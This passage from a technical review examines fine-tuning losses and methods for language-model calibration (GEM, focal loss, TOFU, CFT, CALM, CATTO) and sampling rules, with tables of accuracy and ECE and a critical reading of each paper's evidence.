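Klypa and Cherednichenko's own loss, Tempered Focal (TOFU), takes its direction from GEM and its weight from focal loss. The gradient on logit i is

g(p_y)(sᵢ − tᵢ)

TOFU calculates g from the ordinary probability, because sharpening lowers a small probability further and could give difficult tokens too much weight. For example, at β = 0.8, a target token with 30% probability and a single rival falls to 26%, which would raise its weight at γ = 3 from 0.87 to 0.99. During training, g is treated as a constant, so it scales the gradient without adding a term of its own.

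The next table gives the confidence that each loss converges to on a two-option question, for each true frequency in the left column. The values follow from setting the average gradient to zero. Those for TOFU use γ = 3 and β = 0.8, the settings from its experiments.

| True frequency | Cross-entropy | GEM, β = 0.7 | Focal, γ = 2 | Focal, γ = 3 | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 64% | 58% | 56% | 55% |
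| 90% | 90% | 82% | 69% | 65% | 64% |
| 99% | 99% | 96% | 85% | 78% | 77% |
| Equivalent temperature | 1 | 1.43 | 2.7 | 3.6 | 3.9 |

When there are only two possible next tokens, training with any of these losses has almost exactly the same effect as building a temperature into the weights. A model that fits varied data well would become underconfident, and severely underconfident with TOFU. Its confidence would still rise with the true frequency, so a fitted temperature below 1 could correct the underconfidence. When the alternatives to a token are many and each is unlikely, focal loss can instead make the model slightly overconfident. At γ = 2, for example, a token that is right 15% of the time gets a probability of about 17%.

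On memorised examples, the losses only slow the growth of the gap between logits. If gradient descent could adjust two logits directly, ten times as much training would eventually add about 2.3 to the gap with cross-entropy, 1.6 with GEM, 0.8 with focal loss at γ = 2 and 0.5 with TOFU. Whether a fine-tuned model ends up overconfident or underconfident therefore depends on how much it memorises as well as on the loss.

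### More varied responses

Li, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the base model Llama-3.1-8B for three passes over UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 prompts with responses from other models. GEM raised the average entropy per token on held-out examples from 0.42 to 0.76. They then sampled 32 responses to each of 805 chat questions and kept the one a reward model scored highest. The chosen responses had an estimated win rate against GPT-4's of 50.4% with GEM and 47.3% with cross-entropy. With only one response sampled per question, the rates were 24.9% and 24.5% respectively.

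On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the share of problems solved at least once in 100 attempts rose from 75.5% to 82.5%. GEM also reduced forgetting. After fine-tuning, average accuracy on six general benchmarks fell by 0.3 points with GEM and 1.5 points with cross-entropy.

Part of the gain in variety may come from GEM's built-in temperature. The researchers sampled from all models at a temperature of 0.6. If GEM only divided the logits by 1.43, sampling from it at 0.6 would be equivalent to sampling from a cross-entropy model at about 0.86. A comparison at matched entropy would show how much GEM adds beyond this temperature effect.

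In *TS2*, Xu, Pillai and colleagues (2026) confirmed GEM's advantage in a separate comparison. GEM raised the win rate of the best of 32 responses from 29.8% to 31.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 31.4% to 33.9% for Qwen-2-7B. However, they found that GEM left much of the remaining probability on irrelevant symbols when the model was asked for a single digit.

Xu and colleagues' own method, TS2, trains with sparsemax, a replacement for softmax that can give tokens a probability of exactly zero, and returns to softmax for generation. The sparsemax loss stops widening the gaps between logits once the target's logit is at least one higher than every other token's. With softmax and a large vocabulary, that gap would leave far too much probability on the other tokens, so TS2 adds a penalty on the tokens to which sparsemax gives zero probability. Once sparsemax gives every token except the target zero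 probability, the penalty equals ordinary cross-entropy and again pushes the target's probability towards one. TS2 reached win rates of 33.1% and 37.5%. Xu and colleagues call its probabilities calibrated, but win rates and diversity scores don't measure calibration.

Klypa and Cherednichenko compared the losses by fine-tuning six models with 8 to 14 billion parameters for one pass over Alpaca's 52,000 instructions. They sampled ten responses to each of 129 short prompts and used Self-BLEU to measure how much the wording overlapped, with lower scores meaning more variety. A larger Llama model rated quality from 0 to 5. The table gives overlap followed by quality.

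| Training | Mistral-12B | Llama-3.1-8B | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12.7 / 3.8 | 12.2 / 3.5 | 8.4 / 2.6 |
| Cross-entropy | 44.5 / 4.2 | 44.5 / 4.2 | 35.9 / 3.8 |
| Focal loss | 29.3 / 4.1 | 28.3 / 4.1 | 22.2 / 3.6 |
| GEM | 27.7 / 4.1 | 25.9 / 4.1 | 17.6 / 3.5 |
| TOFU | 21.2 / 4.0 | 20.9 / 4.0 | 16.1 / 3.5 |

TOFU produced the most varied responses of the four fine-tuning losses in the table, with a small loss of quality, and the pattern was the same for the other three models. Variety is easy to achieve if quality can drop. An earlier loss, λ-PR, cut the overlap between Llama's responses to 2.8, but quality fell to 2.1. Focal loss, GEM and TOFU all stayed close to cross-entropy in accuracy on MMLU and the ARC science questions.

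Klypa and Cherednichenko sampled 16 solutions per math problem. The table shows the share of GSM8K problems solved at least once, followed by the average share of correct solutions.

| Training | Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen-2.5-Math-7B | DeepSeek-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 79.2% / 54.5% | 81.7% / 60.1% | 76.0% / 48.0% |
| GEM | 73.2% / 55.5% | 76.2% / 61.5% | 72.4% / 51.2% |
| TOFU | 80.6% / 51.8% | 88.0% / 46.8% | 79.0% / 47.5% |

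These runs changed the sampling temperature along with the loss. Cross-entropy used a temperature of 1, but GEM and TOFU used 0.3 because their results varied too much at 1. Combining 0.3 with the equivalent temperatures above gives about 0.43 for GEM and 1.2 for TOFU, relative to cross-entropy at 1. GEM would then be the least random of the three and TOFU the most, which matches the pattern on GSM8K. But on a harder set of science problems, GEM solved more problems at least once than cross-entropy did with all three models, so temperature can't explain all the differences between the losses.

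### Diversity is not calibration

Higher entropy lowers confidence in both right and wrong answers. Like a single fitted temperature, it can bring average confidence closer to accuracy without making confidence better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

These experiments measured real benefits, but they didn't measure calibration. A developer who can check many attempts, as with computer programs, gains from variety even if the model's probabilities are wrong. Judging calibration requires knowing whether confidence falls more on answers that are likely to be wrong. Self-BLEU, win rates, the number of problems solved in many attempts and average entropy don't measure this.

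GEM may improve calibration. A model that overfits during SFT is overconfident, and GEM slows overfitting while preserving more of the base model's probabilities, which are often well calibrated. But the loss doesn't set β according to how overconfident the model is. Klypa and Cherednichenko chose TOFU's settings mainly by accuracy on ARC, which doesn't measure calibration.

### When the best loss depends on the model

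Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, studied losses that can weight tokens in the opposite way to focal loss. Their main family is

L = (1 − p_y^α) / α

As α approaches zero, this loss becomes cross-entropy. At α = 1 it is 1 − p_y, which the paper writes as −p because the constant doesn't affect training. For any α, the gradient is the cross-entropy gradient times p_y^α. At α = 1, a token with 1% probability gets 1% of its cross-entropy gradient and one with 90% probability gets 90%, so the loss mostly reinforces what the model already predicts.

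Whether this helps depends on how capable the base model already is in the subject. The researchers estimated this by the average probability the model gave to the training tokens before fine-tuning. This average was 0.81 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics, about 0.5 for models on medical reasoning, and about 0.01 on puzzles in which text characters form large letters. The table compares the two losses.

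| Model | Task and measure | Cross-entropy | −p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mathematics, average accuracy on 5 tests | 22.7% | 36.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics, average accuracy on 5 tests | 6.5% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Medicine, average accuracy on 10 tests | 47.2% | 45.9% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Medicine, average accuracy on 10 tests | 33.6% | 33.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Letter puzzles, exact answers | 35.2% | 0% |

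For a strong model, an unlikely training token is often just a different wording or a mistake, so learning it does more harm than good. Cross-entropy computed only on tokens with a probability of at least 0.2 did about as well on mathematics as the loss −p. Unlikely tokens contain what a weak model still has to learn. In general instruction tuning, −p also did better relative to cross-entropy as Qwen2.5 grew from 3 to 14 billion parameters.

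Focal weighting emphasises the unlikely tokens that, according to Li, Qiu and colleagues, a strong mathematical model should mostly ignore. This may also help explain why TOFU's average accuracy on GSM8K was lower than cross-entropy's.

The losses that work best for strong models probably make them overconfident. If A is right 70% of the time and B 30%, the average of −p is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 1. A right-or-wrong reward in reinforcement learning has the same optimum. For α between 0 and 1, the optimal probabilities are proportional to the true frequencies raised to the power 1/(1 − α), which is equivalent to applying a temperature of 1 − α. At α = 0.5, the optimal probability for A is 84%.

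The threshold of 0.2 has a similar effect once a model is confident enough in one answer. At 70% confidence in A, both answers are above the threshold and their gradients balance. If confidence in A rises above 80%, B falls below the threshold and training ignores every example in which B is right. The remaining examples push A's probability towards 1.

Li, Qiu and colleagues measured how much probability the fine-tuned models gave to their training tokens. The −p loss raised the average probability more than cross-entropy did on mathematics, but less on the letter puzzles. The mathematics result fits the expected rise in confidence, but it is weak evidence of overconfidence because −p directly maximises this average, and because the measurement covers training tokens rather than answers to new questions.

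As with GRPO and DPO, better accuracy could lower a nearly certain model's ECE without changing its confidence. Such a model's confidence would be harder to correct afterwards than if it had been trained with GEM or focal loss. At the optimum of the −p loss, a model is fully confident both in answers that are right 70% of the time and in answers that are right 95% of the time, and no temperature can give the two different confidences.

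## Fine-tuning with an explicit calibration objective

GEM, focal loss and TOFU change a model's confidence only as a side effect, but three other fine-tuning methods are designed to improve calibration. Calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT) retrains a model after preference alignment, CALM learns a scale and a shift for every vocabulary item during fine-tuning, and CATTO adds a calibration term to DPO. Each method's paper reports a lower ECE than the untreated models have, but the calibration term often explains little of the improvement.

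### Retraining an aligned model on answers

Preference alignment can make a model favour the better of two responses more strongly than people do. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) call this preference collapse in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*. They argue that it carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not it is right. Their remedy starts from the aligned model, because developers often don't release the earlier versions.

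CFT fine-tunes the model on questions with known answers, using the cross-entropy of the answer letter. The researchers also designed a calibration term, but it made little difference with CFT, so they reported results without it. The published CFT results therefore come from ordinary supervised fine-tuning, with five passes over 3,000 multiple-choice questions at a low learning rate (5 × 10⁻⁶).

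The questions came from MMLU, MedMCQA and OpenBookQA. The table gives ECE in percentage points, first on new questions from these sources and then on ARC-Challenge, a set of harder school science questions.

| Model | Untreated | One temperature | CFT | Regularised CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (Tulu version) | 19.5 / 12.1 | 11.3 / 6.8 | 2.4 / 6.9 | 9.0 / 8.1 |
| Vicuna-7B | 14.2 / 8.5 | 6.0 / 2.2 | 3.8 / 3.3 | 4.7 / 6.7 |
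| OLMo-2-7B | 15.6 / 13.3 | 6.7 / 11.6 | 5.4 / 2.3 | 9.9 / 7.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 20.1 / 13.2 | 8.0 / 9.9 | 6.5 / 4.2 | 9.8 / 7.3 |

CFT lowered ECE in every case and raised in-domain accuracy by 1 to 4 points. This agrees with earlier evidence from Xie, Liu and Yao that a short round of SFT on labelled answers can recalibrate a saturated model. The models also kept their quality as chat assistants. Llama's win rate against GPT-4o, with GPT-4 as the judge, was 21.4% before CFT and 22.6% after.

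A single temperature gave lower in-domain classwise ECE than CFT for all four models. Classwise ECE compares the probability of every option, not just the top one, with how often that option is right. For Llama, it was 3.4 points with a temperature and 5.8 with CFT. After CFT, Llama's probabilities for individual letters were still biased, but the biases partly cancelled when the researchers combined the letters in one diagram.

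### Calibratable and non-calibratable regimes

Xiao and colleagues also propose a theory of when calibration lowers accuracy. Let a* be the highest accuracy that a model can reach with an ECE of zero. They call a model calibratable if its accuracy is below a*, and non-calibratable if it is above. By definition, a non-calibratable model has a nonzero ECE.

To estimate the size of that error, they define the target calibration error as the average distance between a model's probabilities and p*:

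TCE = average over questions of (1/K) Σⱼ |p*ⱼ − pⱼ|

Classwise ECE never exceeds this distance. For any accuracy a, some model has a TCE of at most 2|a* − a|. If a* is 60%, for example, some model with 55% accuracy has a TCE of at most 10 points, and some model with 70% accuracy has a TCE of at most 20 points. This bound does not hold for every model, and a badly trained one can have a much higher TCE.

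The theory doesn't establish that a trade-off exists in practice. The proofs of the bounds assume that the model can represent any distribution. Such a model could give each correct answer a probability of 1, which makes a* 100% and leaves no non-calibratable regime. Even a real model could bring its confidence ECE to zero without changing its answers by always stating its average accuracy, but its confidence would then not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The two regimes are better read as a conjecture about what fine-tuning tends to produce. Xiao and colleagues leave open what the threshold is for real networks, and they classify aligned models as calibratable because CFT improved calibration without lowering accuracy.

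### Does the calibration term help?

Regularised CFT (RCFT) is for developers who want higher accuracy. It also trains the model to predict the text of the questions, and it adds the calibration term. The procedure repeats four steps:

1. Sort the training questions into bins by the model's confidence.
2. Calculate the accuracy in each bin.
3. For each question, build a target distribution that gives the model's chosen option its bin's accuracy and divides the rest among the other options.
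4. Train on cross-entropy plus λ times the squared difference between the target and the model's option probabilities.

If the model is right on 70% of the questions in its 90–100% bin, the target for each chosen option in that bin is 70%. The next table shows ECE (in points) and accuracy on in-domain questions for different values of the weight λ. The main results use λ = 1.

| Model | λ = 0 | λ = 0.4 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.8 | Calibration term only |
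|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.8 / 89.6% | 15.4 / 84.1% | 9.0 / 83.4% | 1.8 / 43.7% | 0.0 / 24.8% |
| Vicuna-7B | 12.2 / 83.2% | 16.2 / 73.2% | 4.7 / 60.2% | 10.5 / 38.8% | 1.3 / 22.9% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 10.0 / 88.5% | 17.7 / 84.3% | 9.9 / 85.1% | 0.4 / 49.0% | 0.3 / 27.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 9.8 / 90.9% | 13.2 / 80.9% | 9.8 / 83.0% | 3.7 / 42.2% | 0.2 / 26.7% |

At λ = 1, the calibration term left the ECE of three models almost unchanged and lowered their accuracy by 3 to 8 points. Only Vicuna's ECE improved, and its accuracy fell by 23 points. When trained on the calibration term alone, all four models ended up guessing, because a model that gives every option 25% is perfectly calibrated. The term also measures accuracy on the training questions. Once a model has memorised them, its accuracy in the top bin is close to 100%, so the target no longer discourages certainty.

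Surprisingly, training Llama on 3,000 questions with RCFT raised its in-domain accuracy from 62.3% to 83.4% but did no better than CFT on ARC-Challenge (79.9% with RCFT, 80.0% with CFT). Similar or repeated questions in the training and test sets could produce this pattern.

### CALM's two levels

CALM (August 2026) extends temperature scaling from a single number to the whole vocabulary and moves it into training. As *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* explains, it replaces each token's logit zᵢ with

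dᵢzᵢ + lᵢ

where dᵢ is a positive scale and lᵢ a shift. For Llama 3.1, with 128,256 tokens, this adds 256,512 numbers. CALM chooses them and the model's weights at two levels:

- At the lower level, it trains the weights to minimise cross-entropy on the training responses, calculated from the adjusted logits.
- At the upper level, it chooses the scales and shifts that give the highest entropy on held-out inputs, on condition that the weights remain optimal for those scales and shifts.

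The upper level needs no correct answers because entropy depends only on the model's probabilities, but this also means it doesn't measure whether confidence has fallen to match accuracy. The paper argues that aligned models are usually overconfident, so raising their entropy should take them through a well-calibrated point before their probabilities become uniform. The lower level is supposed to keep entropy from rising too far.

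However, a fully flexible network could cancel any scale or shift. If CALM doubled dᵢ, the network could halve zᵢ and keep the same probabilities. Minimizing the training loss would then give the same adjusted probabilities for every choice of scales and shifts, leaving the upper level nothing to optimize. CALM's effect must therefore come from the limits of real training, which makes it sensitive to settings such as the learning rate.

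### The first-order shortcut

Solving the two-level problem exactly would require knowing how the best weights change with each scale and shift. The formula for this inverts a matrix of second derivatives with one row for every trained weight, which is infeasible for a large model. CALM instead adapts BOME (Bilevel Optimization Made Easy), a method from 2022 that uses only ordinary gradients:

1. Copy the model and train the copy for 20 steps with the scales and shifts fixed.
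2. Subtract the copy's training loss from the current model's loss. This difference, the residual, estimates how far the weights are from optimal.
3. Calculate e, the gradient of minus the entropy on held-out inputs, and r, the gradient of the residual.
4. Move the weights, scales and shifts against the combined gradient e + λr, where λ = max(0.5 − e·r/‖r‖², 0).

This choice of λ makes each small step reduce the residual, even if the step lowers entropy. If e and r are equal, λ is zero because raising entropy already reduces the residual. If they have the same length but opposite directions, λ is 1.5 and the combined gradient is 0.5r, so the step reduces the training loss but also lowers entropy.

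As printed, the formula treats the copy's loss as a constant. This would remove the copy from the gradient r, and the 20 steps would have no effect. The derivation makes sense only if the scales and shifts in the copy's loss can also vary, so this is probably a notation error.

A CALM run on a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters takes about two hours and 38 GB of memory on one A100 GPU, while fitting a temperature takes less than a minute.

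### From general instructions to exam questions

CALM's main test measures transfer from training on Alpaca's general instructions to multiple-choice questions from MMLU, MedMCQA, OpenBookQA and ARC-Challenge. It uses the same four model families as CFT, which four of CALM's five authors also developed. The table gives accuracy and ECE (in points). "Entropy penalty" means ordinary fine-tuning with a fixed reward for higher entropy.

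| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Vicuna-7B | OLMo-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 17.8 / 66.8% | 5.8 / 44.7% | 11.2 / 59.7% | 33.5 / 59.8% |
| One temperature | 25.1 / 66.8% | 9.5 / 44.7% | 6.1 / 59.7% | 27.4 / 59.8% |
| Entropy penalty | 14.3 / 66.5% | 4.8 / 45.7% | 13.9 / 58.0% | 21.0 / 44.2% |
| CFT | 17.1 / 64.1% | 17.5 / 42.2% | 18.1 / 62.5% | 20.4 / 49.3% |
| CALM | 10.5 / 64.5% | 3.8 / 45.0% | 8.8 / 59.0% | 8.2 / 51.6% |

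CALM had the lowest ECE for three of the four models, but it lowered Mistral's accuracy by 8 points. It also lowered Llama's average accuracy on five general benchmarks from 72.8% to 67.0%.

The fitted temperature made Llama's calibration worse because the best value on Alpaca was 0.53, which raises confidence, while the best value on the exam questions was 2.18. For all four models, the Alpaca temperature was too low for the exam questions. A temperature fitted to general text is a poor choice for answer letters, but temperatures can transfer in other cases. In the CFT study, temperatures fitted to one collection of exam questions lowered ECE on ARC-Challenge for every model.

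The advantage for Llama is also uncertain. Across three random seeds, Llama's ECE after CALM averaged 11.0 points with a standard deviation of 8.5, so the improvement over the untreated model was smaller than the typical variation between runs. Its accuracy averaged 61.9%. Mistral's ECE averaged 14.9 with a standard deviation of 12.1, so the 8.2 in the table came from a favourable run, but even the average is far below the untreated model's 33.5. Results for Vicuna and OLMo varied by only about 0.2 points.

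CALM was also tuned more than CFT. The researchers tried up to 12 combinations of learning rates per model and kept the one with the lowest ECE among those with at least 80% of the original accuracy. The ECEs listed for the winning combinations are identical to the reported test results, so the selection seems to have used the labelled test questions. A temperature chosen on those questions would probably have come close to the in-domain results below. CFT was run with a single setting in this test, and on general instructions rather than the exam questions it was designed for.

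The paper concludes from the entropy penalty's weaker results that no fixed weight can match the two-level method. But its experiments used only weights of 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁶, which are so small that training was almost ordinary SFT. Larger weights would have been a fairer test of entropy as a training objective.

For Mistral, most of CALM's gain depended on giving each token its own scale and shift. With a single scale and shift for all tokens, ECE was 31.4 points and accuracy was 59.9%. This fits the paper's explanation that alignment makes a model favour some letters over others, which a shared scale can't correct. But separate scales and shifts can also change the model's answers, and here the new answers were more often wrong.

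### In-domain results that reverse the ranking

Training and fitting on exam questions gave a very different order.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Vicuna-7B | OLMo-2-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One temperature | 2.2 / 66.8% | 2.9 / 44.7% | 5.9 / 59.7% | 5.6 / 59.8% |
| Label smoothing | 5.0 / 65.9% | 6.5 / 42.7% | 5.1 / 62.1% | 19.0 / 53.5% |
| CFT | 24.1 / 71.7% | 23.9 / 56.4% | 23.7 / 69.4% | 24.5 / 67.2% |
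| CALM | 17.5 / 68.1% | 3.8 / 45.7% | 8.6 / 62.2% | 25.3 / 60.9% |

A single temperature was best for three models and close to the best for OLMo. CALM raised accuracy by 1 to 2.5 points but barely lowered Llama's ECE, from 17.8 to 17.5. If labelled questions from the intended task are available, there is little reason to use CALM for calibration alone.

The results for CFT contradict those in the CFT paper. Llama's in-domain ECE after CFT was 2.4 points in that paper and 24.1 here, while its ECE with a fitted temperature was 11.3 there and 2.2 here. The two test sets have somewhat different mixes of questions, but that can hardly explain a tenfold difference in CFT's error.

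Training settings probably explain much of it. CALM ran CFT with a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, 20 times the original, though with batches eight times as large. Its loss included a calibration term, but this was scaled by 0.001 and then by 0.5, so the loss was again almost pure cross-entropy. Llama learned more from the questions than in the original CFT experiment, reaching 71.7% accuracy instead of 64.1%. If it was overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence was about 96%. This looks like SFT that has continued long enough to widen the logit gaps on memorised answers. If so, CFT's calibration depends on restrained training, because neither study used a calibration term large enough to matter.

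The shared authorship makes it unlikely that unfamiliarity with CFT caused the difference, but it also means that the comparison between CFT and CALM is not independent.

### Open-ended answers and the collapse of label smoothing

The researchers also trained the models on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and tested them on TriviaQA. They measured semantic confidence from 20 sampled answers to each question. CFT's figures use the best of three weights for its calibration term. The table gives ECE in points.

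| Method | Llama-3.1-8B | Vicuna-7B | OLMo-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 5.1 | 14.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 | 8.5 |
| Entropy penalty | 7.5 | 7.6 | 14.4 | 11.1 | 10.2 |
| CFT | 7.5 | 12.2 | 16.0 | 8.7 | 11.1 |
| Label smoothing | 91.7 | 100.0 | 30.5 | 36.3 | 64.6 |
| CALM | 4.9 | 11.1 | 7.2 | 3.7 | 6.7 |

CALM was the only method that improved on the average of the untreated models, and it was at least as accurate as they were. But the test used only 300 questions, so the measured accuracy alone has a standard error of nearly 3 points. CALM's results for Llama and OLMo are indistinguishable from those of the untreated models, and its gains of 3 to 4 points for Vicuna and Mistral are only slightly larger than the noise.

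An ECE of 100 points means that Vicuna gave the same answer in every sample and was always wrong. This result is weak evidence about the usual form of label smoothing, because the smoothing rate for each question in this study was one minus the model's accuracy at that level of confidence. If this rule applied to PopQA, a question from a bin with 20% accuracy would have a target of 20% for the correct token and 80% for the rest of the vocabulary. Such targets would teach a model to produce nonsense on any subject where its accuracy is low. Huang, Lu and Zeng used a fixed rate of 0.1, and accuracy in their experiments hardly changed.

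### Adding a calibration term to DPO

CFT and CALM repair a model after alignment. Parikh, Panchal and colleagues (2026), in *CATTO*, try to prevent the damage by changing DPO itself. DPO compares the probabilities of preferred and rejected responses only with each other, so CATTO (Calibration Aware Token-level Training Objective) adds a term for each token that depends on the confidence itself. If c is the probability of the model's top token and z̃ is an estimate of the chance that this token is right, the term is

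L = z̃(1 − c) + (1 − z̃)c

CATTO averages it over the tokens of each response and adds it to the DPO loss with a weight λ. The estimate z̃ comes from the model's own probabilities:

z̃ = σ(p_y − p_r)

where p_y is the probability of the token in the training response, p_r is the highest probability of any other token, and σ is the same function as in the DPO loss. For the rejected response, the target is 1 − z̃ instead.

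Parikh and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, then compared several ways of training it further. They tested it on choosing the best of four chatbot responses (Reward Bench 2), judging whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI and ANLI), predicting which of two summaries people preferred (TLDR), and CommonsenseQA. The model reasons before answering, and its confidence is the probability it assigns to its answer label. The table gives in-domain ECE in points. "DPO + BCE" replaces CATTO's term with binary cross-entropy towards the same target.

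| Test | SFT | DPO | DPO, then RCFT | DPO + BCE | CATTO | Accuracy, DPO → CATTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Bench 2 | 21.7 | 19.4 | 15.3 | 15.8 | 15.1 | 65.4% → 64.1% |
| SNLI | 25.2 | 26.7 | 22.9 | 20.3 | 19.1 | 75.4% → 78.5% |
| ANLI | 24.7 | 24.7 | 23.7 | 24.2 | 22.5 | 72.0% → 72.5% |
| TLDR | 28.1 | 28.5 | 27.6 | 26.7 | 26.0 | 63.9% → 64.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 25.8 | 25.9 | 24.8 | 23.9 | 23.3 | 73.4% → 73.1% |

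CATTO's calibration error was 2 to 8 points lower than DPO's and 0.2 to 1.2 points lower than that of the best alternative based on DPO. It adds almost no computation to DPO, whereas RCFT took 18 to 39 times as much. But CATTO's error is still large, at 15 to 26 points. DPO did little to worsen calibration here, since the SFT model was already about as badly calibrated. Label smoothing during SFT gave an error of 15.8 points on ANLI, well below CATTO's, but 42.2 on CommonsenseQA.

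Temperature scaling appears to do badly in this study, with ECEs of 20 to 28 points. It also changed accuracy, which rescaling an answer's logits can't do. The temperature seems to have affected how the model sampled its reasoning, whereas the usual method fits a temperature to stored answer logits.

For the out-of-domain tests, the researchers trained on MMLU. CATTO had the lowest ECE on all five tests, up to 10 points below DPO's. But its accuracy was worse than guessing on Reward Bench 2 (17%, compared with 25% for guessing) and TLDR (30%, compared with 50%). The models probably often failed to produce a valid label, which makes these results weak evidence about calibration on unfamiliar questions.

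### Where CATTO's loss is lowest

CATTO's term comes from the average absolute difference between confidence and outcome (1 for a right token, 0 for a wrong one). If the model is right with probability z, this average is

z(1 − c) + (1 − z)c = z + (1 − 2z)c

The average absolute difference between confidence c and correctness is linear in c, so its minimum lies at one end of the range. If the probability z of being right is above one half, the minimum is at c = 1, and if z is below one half, it is at the lowest possible confidence. For a model that is right 70% of the time, the average absolute difference is 0.42 at 70% confidence and only 0.30 at 100%. The Brier score is instead lower at 70% confidence (0.21) than at 100% (0.30).

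Parikh and colleagues justify the term by proving that the average absolute difference is never smaller than ECE. But lowering this upper bound does not necessarily lower ECE. In the example, raising confidence from 70% to 100% reduces the bound from 0.42 to 0.30 but increases ECE from 0 to 0.30. The term is not a proper scoring rule, and with a fixed target it has the same optimum as a right-or-wrong reward.

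In CATTO, the target moves with the model's probabilities. The difference p_y − p_r lies between −1 and 1, so z̃ stays between 26.9% and 73.1%. With two options, the term raises confidence when the top token is right and lowers it when the token is wrong, and the two effects are equally strong at any given confidence. When the model can't tell the questions apart, its confidence therefore moves towards 100% if it is right more than half the time and towards 50% if it is right less than half the time. This means the moving target doesn't make 70% confidence optimal for a model that is right 70% of the time.

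### What explains the gains?

Accuracy on SNLI rose by 3.2 points, which probably accounts for part of the improvement there. On the other tests, accuracy changed too little or in the wrong direction to explain the improvement.

The rest probably comes from the contrast between right and wrong tokens. When a model can partly distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, raising confidence in the right ones and lowering it in the wrong ones improves discrimination and can also lower ECE. After DPO, the model's ECE on SNLI was 26.7 points, but its error rate was only 24.6%. A model that was overconfident at every confidence level could not have an ECE above its error rate, so some answers must have been underconfident. CATTO's term can correct both overconfidence and underconfidence.

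The rejected responses may be especially useful. The experiment by Yaldiz and colleagues suggests that a model that has just read faulty reasoning will usually be confident in the faulty conclusion. The construction of the data implies that the rejected responses end in wrong answers. If so, CATTO lowers confidence in these cases. At positions where the preferred and rejected responses are still identical, the two terms always add up to 1 and have no effect.

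The comparison with binary cross-entropy also suggests that the exact shape of the loss matters little in-domain. With a fixed target, binary cross-entropy is lowest when c equals z̃, which is never above 73.1%, while CATTO's term can be lowest at 100%. Yet the two methods' in-domain ECE differed by at most 1.7 points. Both methods apply the same estimate of correctness to both responses, and this seems to account for most of the in-domain gain on every test except ANLI. Out of domain, CATTO's ECE was 1 to 11 points lower, so the shape may matter more there, but low accuracy on some of those tests makes this hard to judge.

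CATTO's weight, λ, also has to stay small to avoid interfering with DPO. Parikh and colleagues prove that the term preserves the learned preferences if λ is below 2Δ/n, where Δ is the smallest DPO margin between a preferred and a rejected response and n is the number of tokens. For a margin of 1 and a response of 500 tokens, this limit is 0.004. With a weight this small, DPO may keep confidence from reaching the extremes that CATTO's term favours.

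### Choosing among several answers with Confidence@k

Parikh and colleagues also use the model's confidence to choose between answers. Their rule, Confidence@k, samples k responses to a question and keeps the one whose answer label has the highest probability. If confidence equalled the probability of being right, this choice would be right as often as possible. The next table compares the accuracy of a single response, generated by always picking the most likely next token, with the accuracy of the response the rule keeps from eight samples.

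| Test | DPO, one response | DPO, best of 8 | CATTO, one response | CATTO, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Bench 2 | 65.4% | 65.4% | 64.1% | 72.2% |
| SNLI | 75.4% | 68.5% | 78.5% | 82.8% |
| ANLI | 72.0% | 68.5% | 72.5% | 81.5% |
| TLDR | 63.9% | 62.4% | 64.3% | 70.3% |
| CommonsenseQA | 73.4% | 67.5% | 73.1% | 74.3% |

Selecting by confidence never helped the DPO model, but it raised CATTO's accuracy by 1 to 9 points. The rule uses only the ranking of the candidates by confidence, so it would make the same choices if all confidences were far too high. The gains are therefore evidence that CATTO's confidence better discriminates between answers to the same question, which can't be inferred from the ECE figures. Label smoothing showed a similar effect on ANLI, where accuracy rose from 71.9% to 78.5%, but on CommonsenseQA accuracy fell from 70.9% to 59.4%. Comparing CATTO's results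 with a majority vote over the same eight samples would show how much of its gain comes from its confidence and how much from having more attempts to choose from.

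## Changing how tokens are sampled

Training losses change a model's logits, and a fitted temperature changes the probabilities calculated from them. A sampling rule is used later, to choose the next token. It doesn't change the logits for a given context, but the token it chooses affects the logits for later tokens. The rule also changes any confidence score calculated from the probabilities it modifies or from how often repeated samples agree.

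### Temperature, top-p and min-p

Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Sampling at temperature T divides the logits by T, as in temperature scaling, and then draws a token at random from the resulting distribution. Developers usually choose the sampling temperature to control how varied the text is, rather than fitting it to labelled answers.

Truncation rules remove unlikely tokens before the draw and rescale the remaining probabilities to sum to 1:

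- Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens.
- Top-p keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.
- Min-p keeps every token whose probability is at least a fraction p of the highest probability.

Suppose four tokens have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. Top-p at 0.9 keeps the first three, because the first two add up to only 0.85. Dividing the three probabilities by their sum of 0.95 gives 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11. Min-p at 0.2 sets a threshold of 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.12 and keeps the first two, whose probabilities become 0.71 and 0.29.

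The model still gives the first token a probability of 0.60. If that value was calibrated, the probability after truncation is too high by 3 percentage points with top-p and 11 with min-p. Truncation never lowers the top token's probability, so it can't correct overconfidence in a single prediction.

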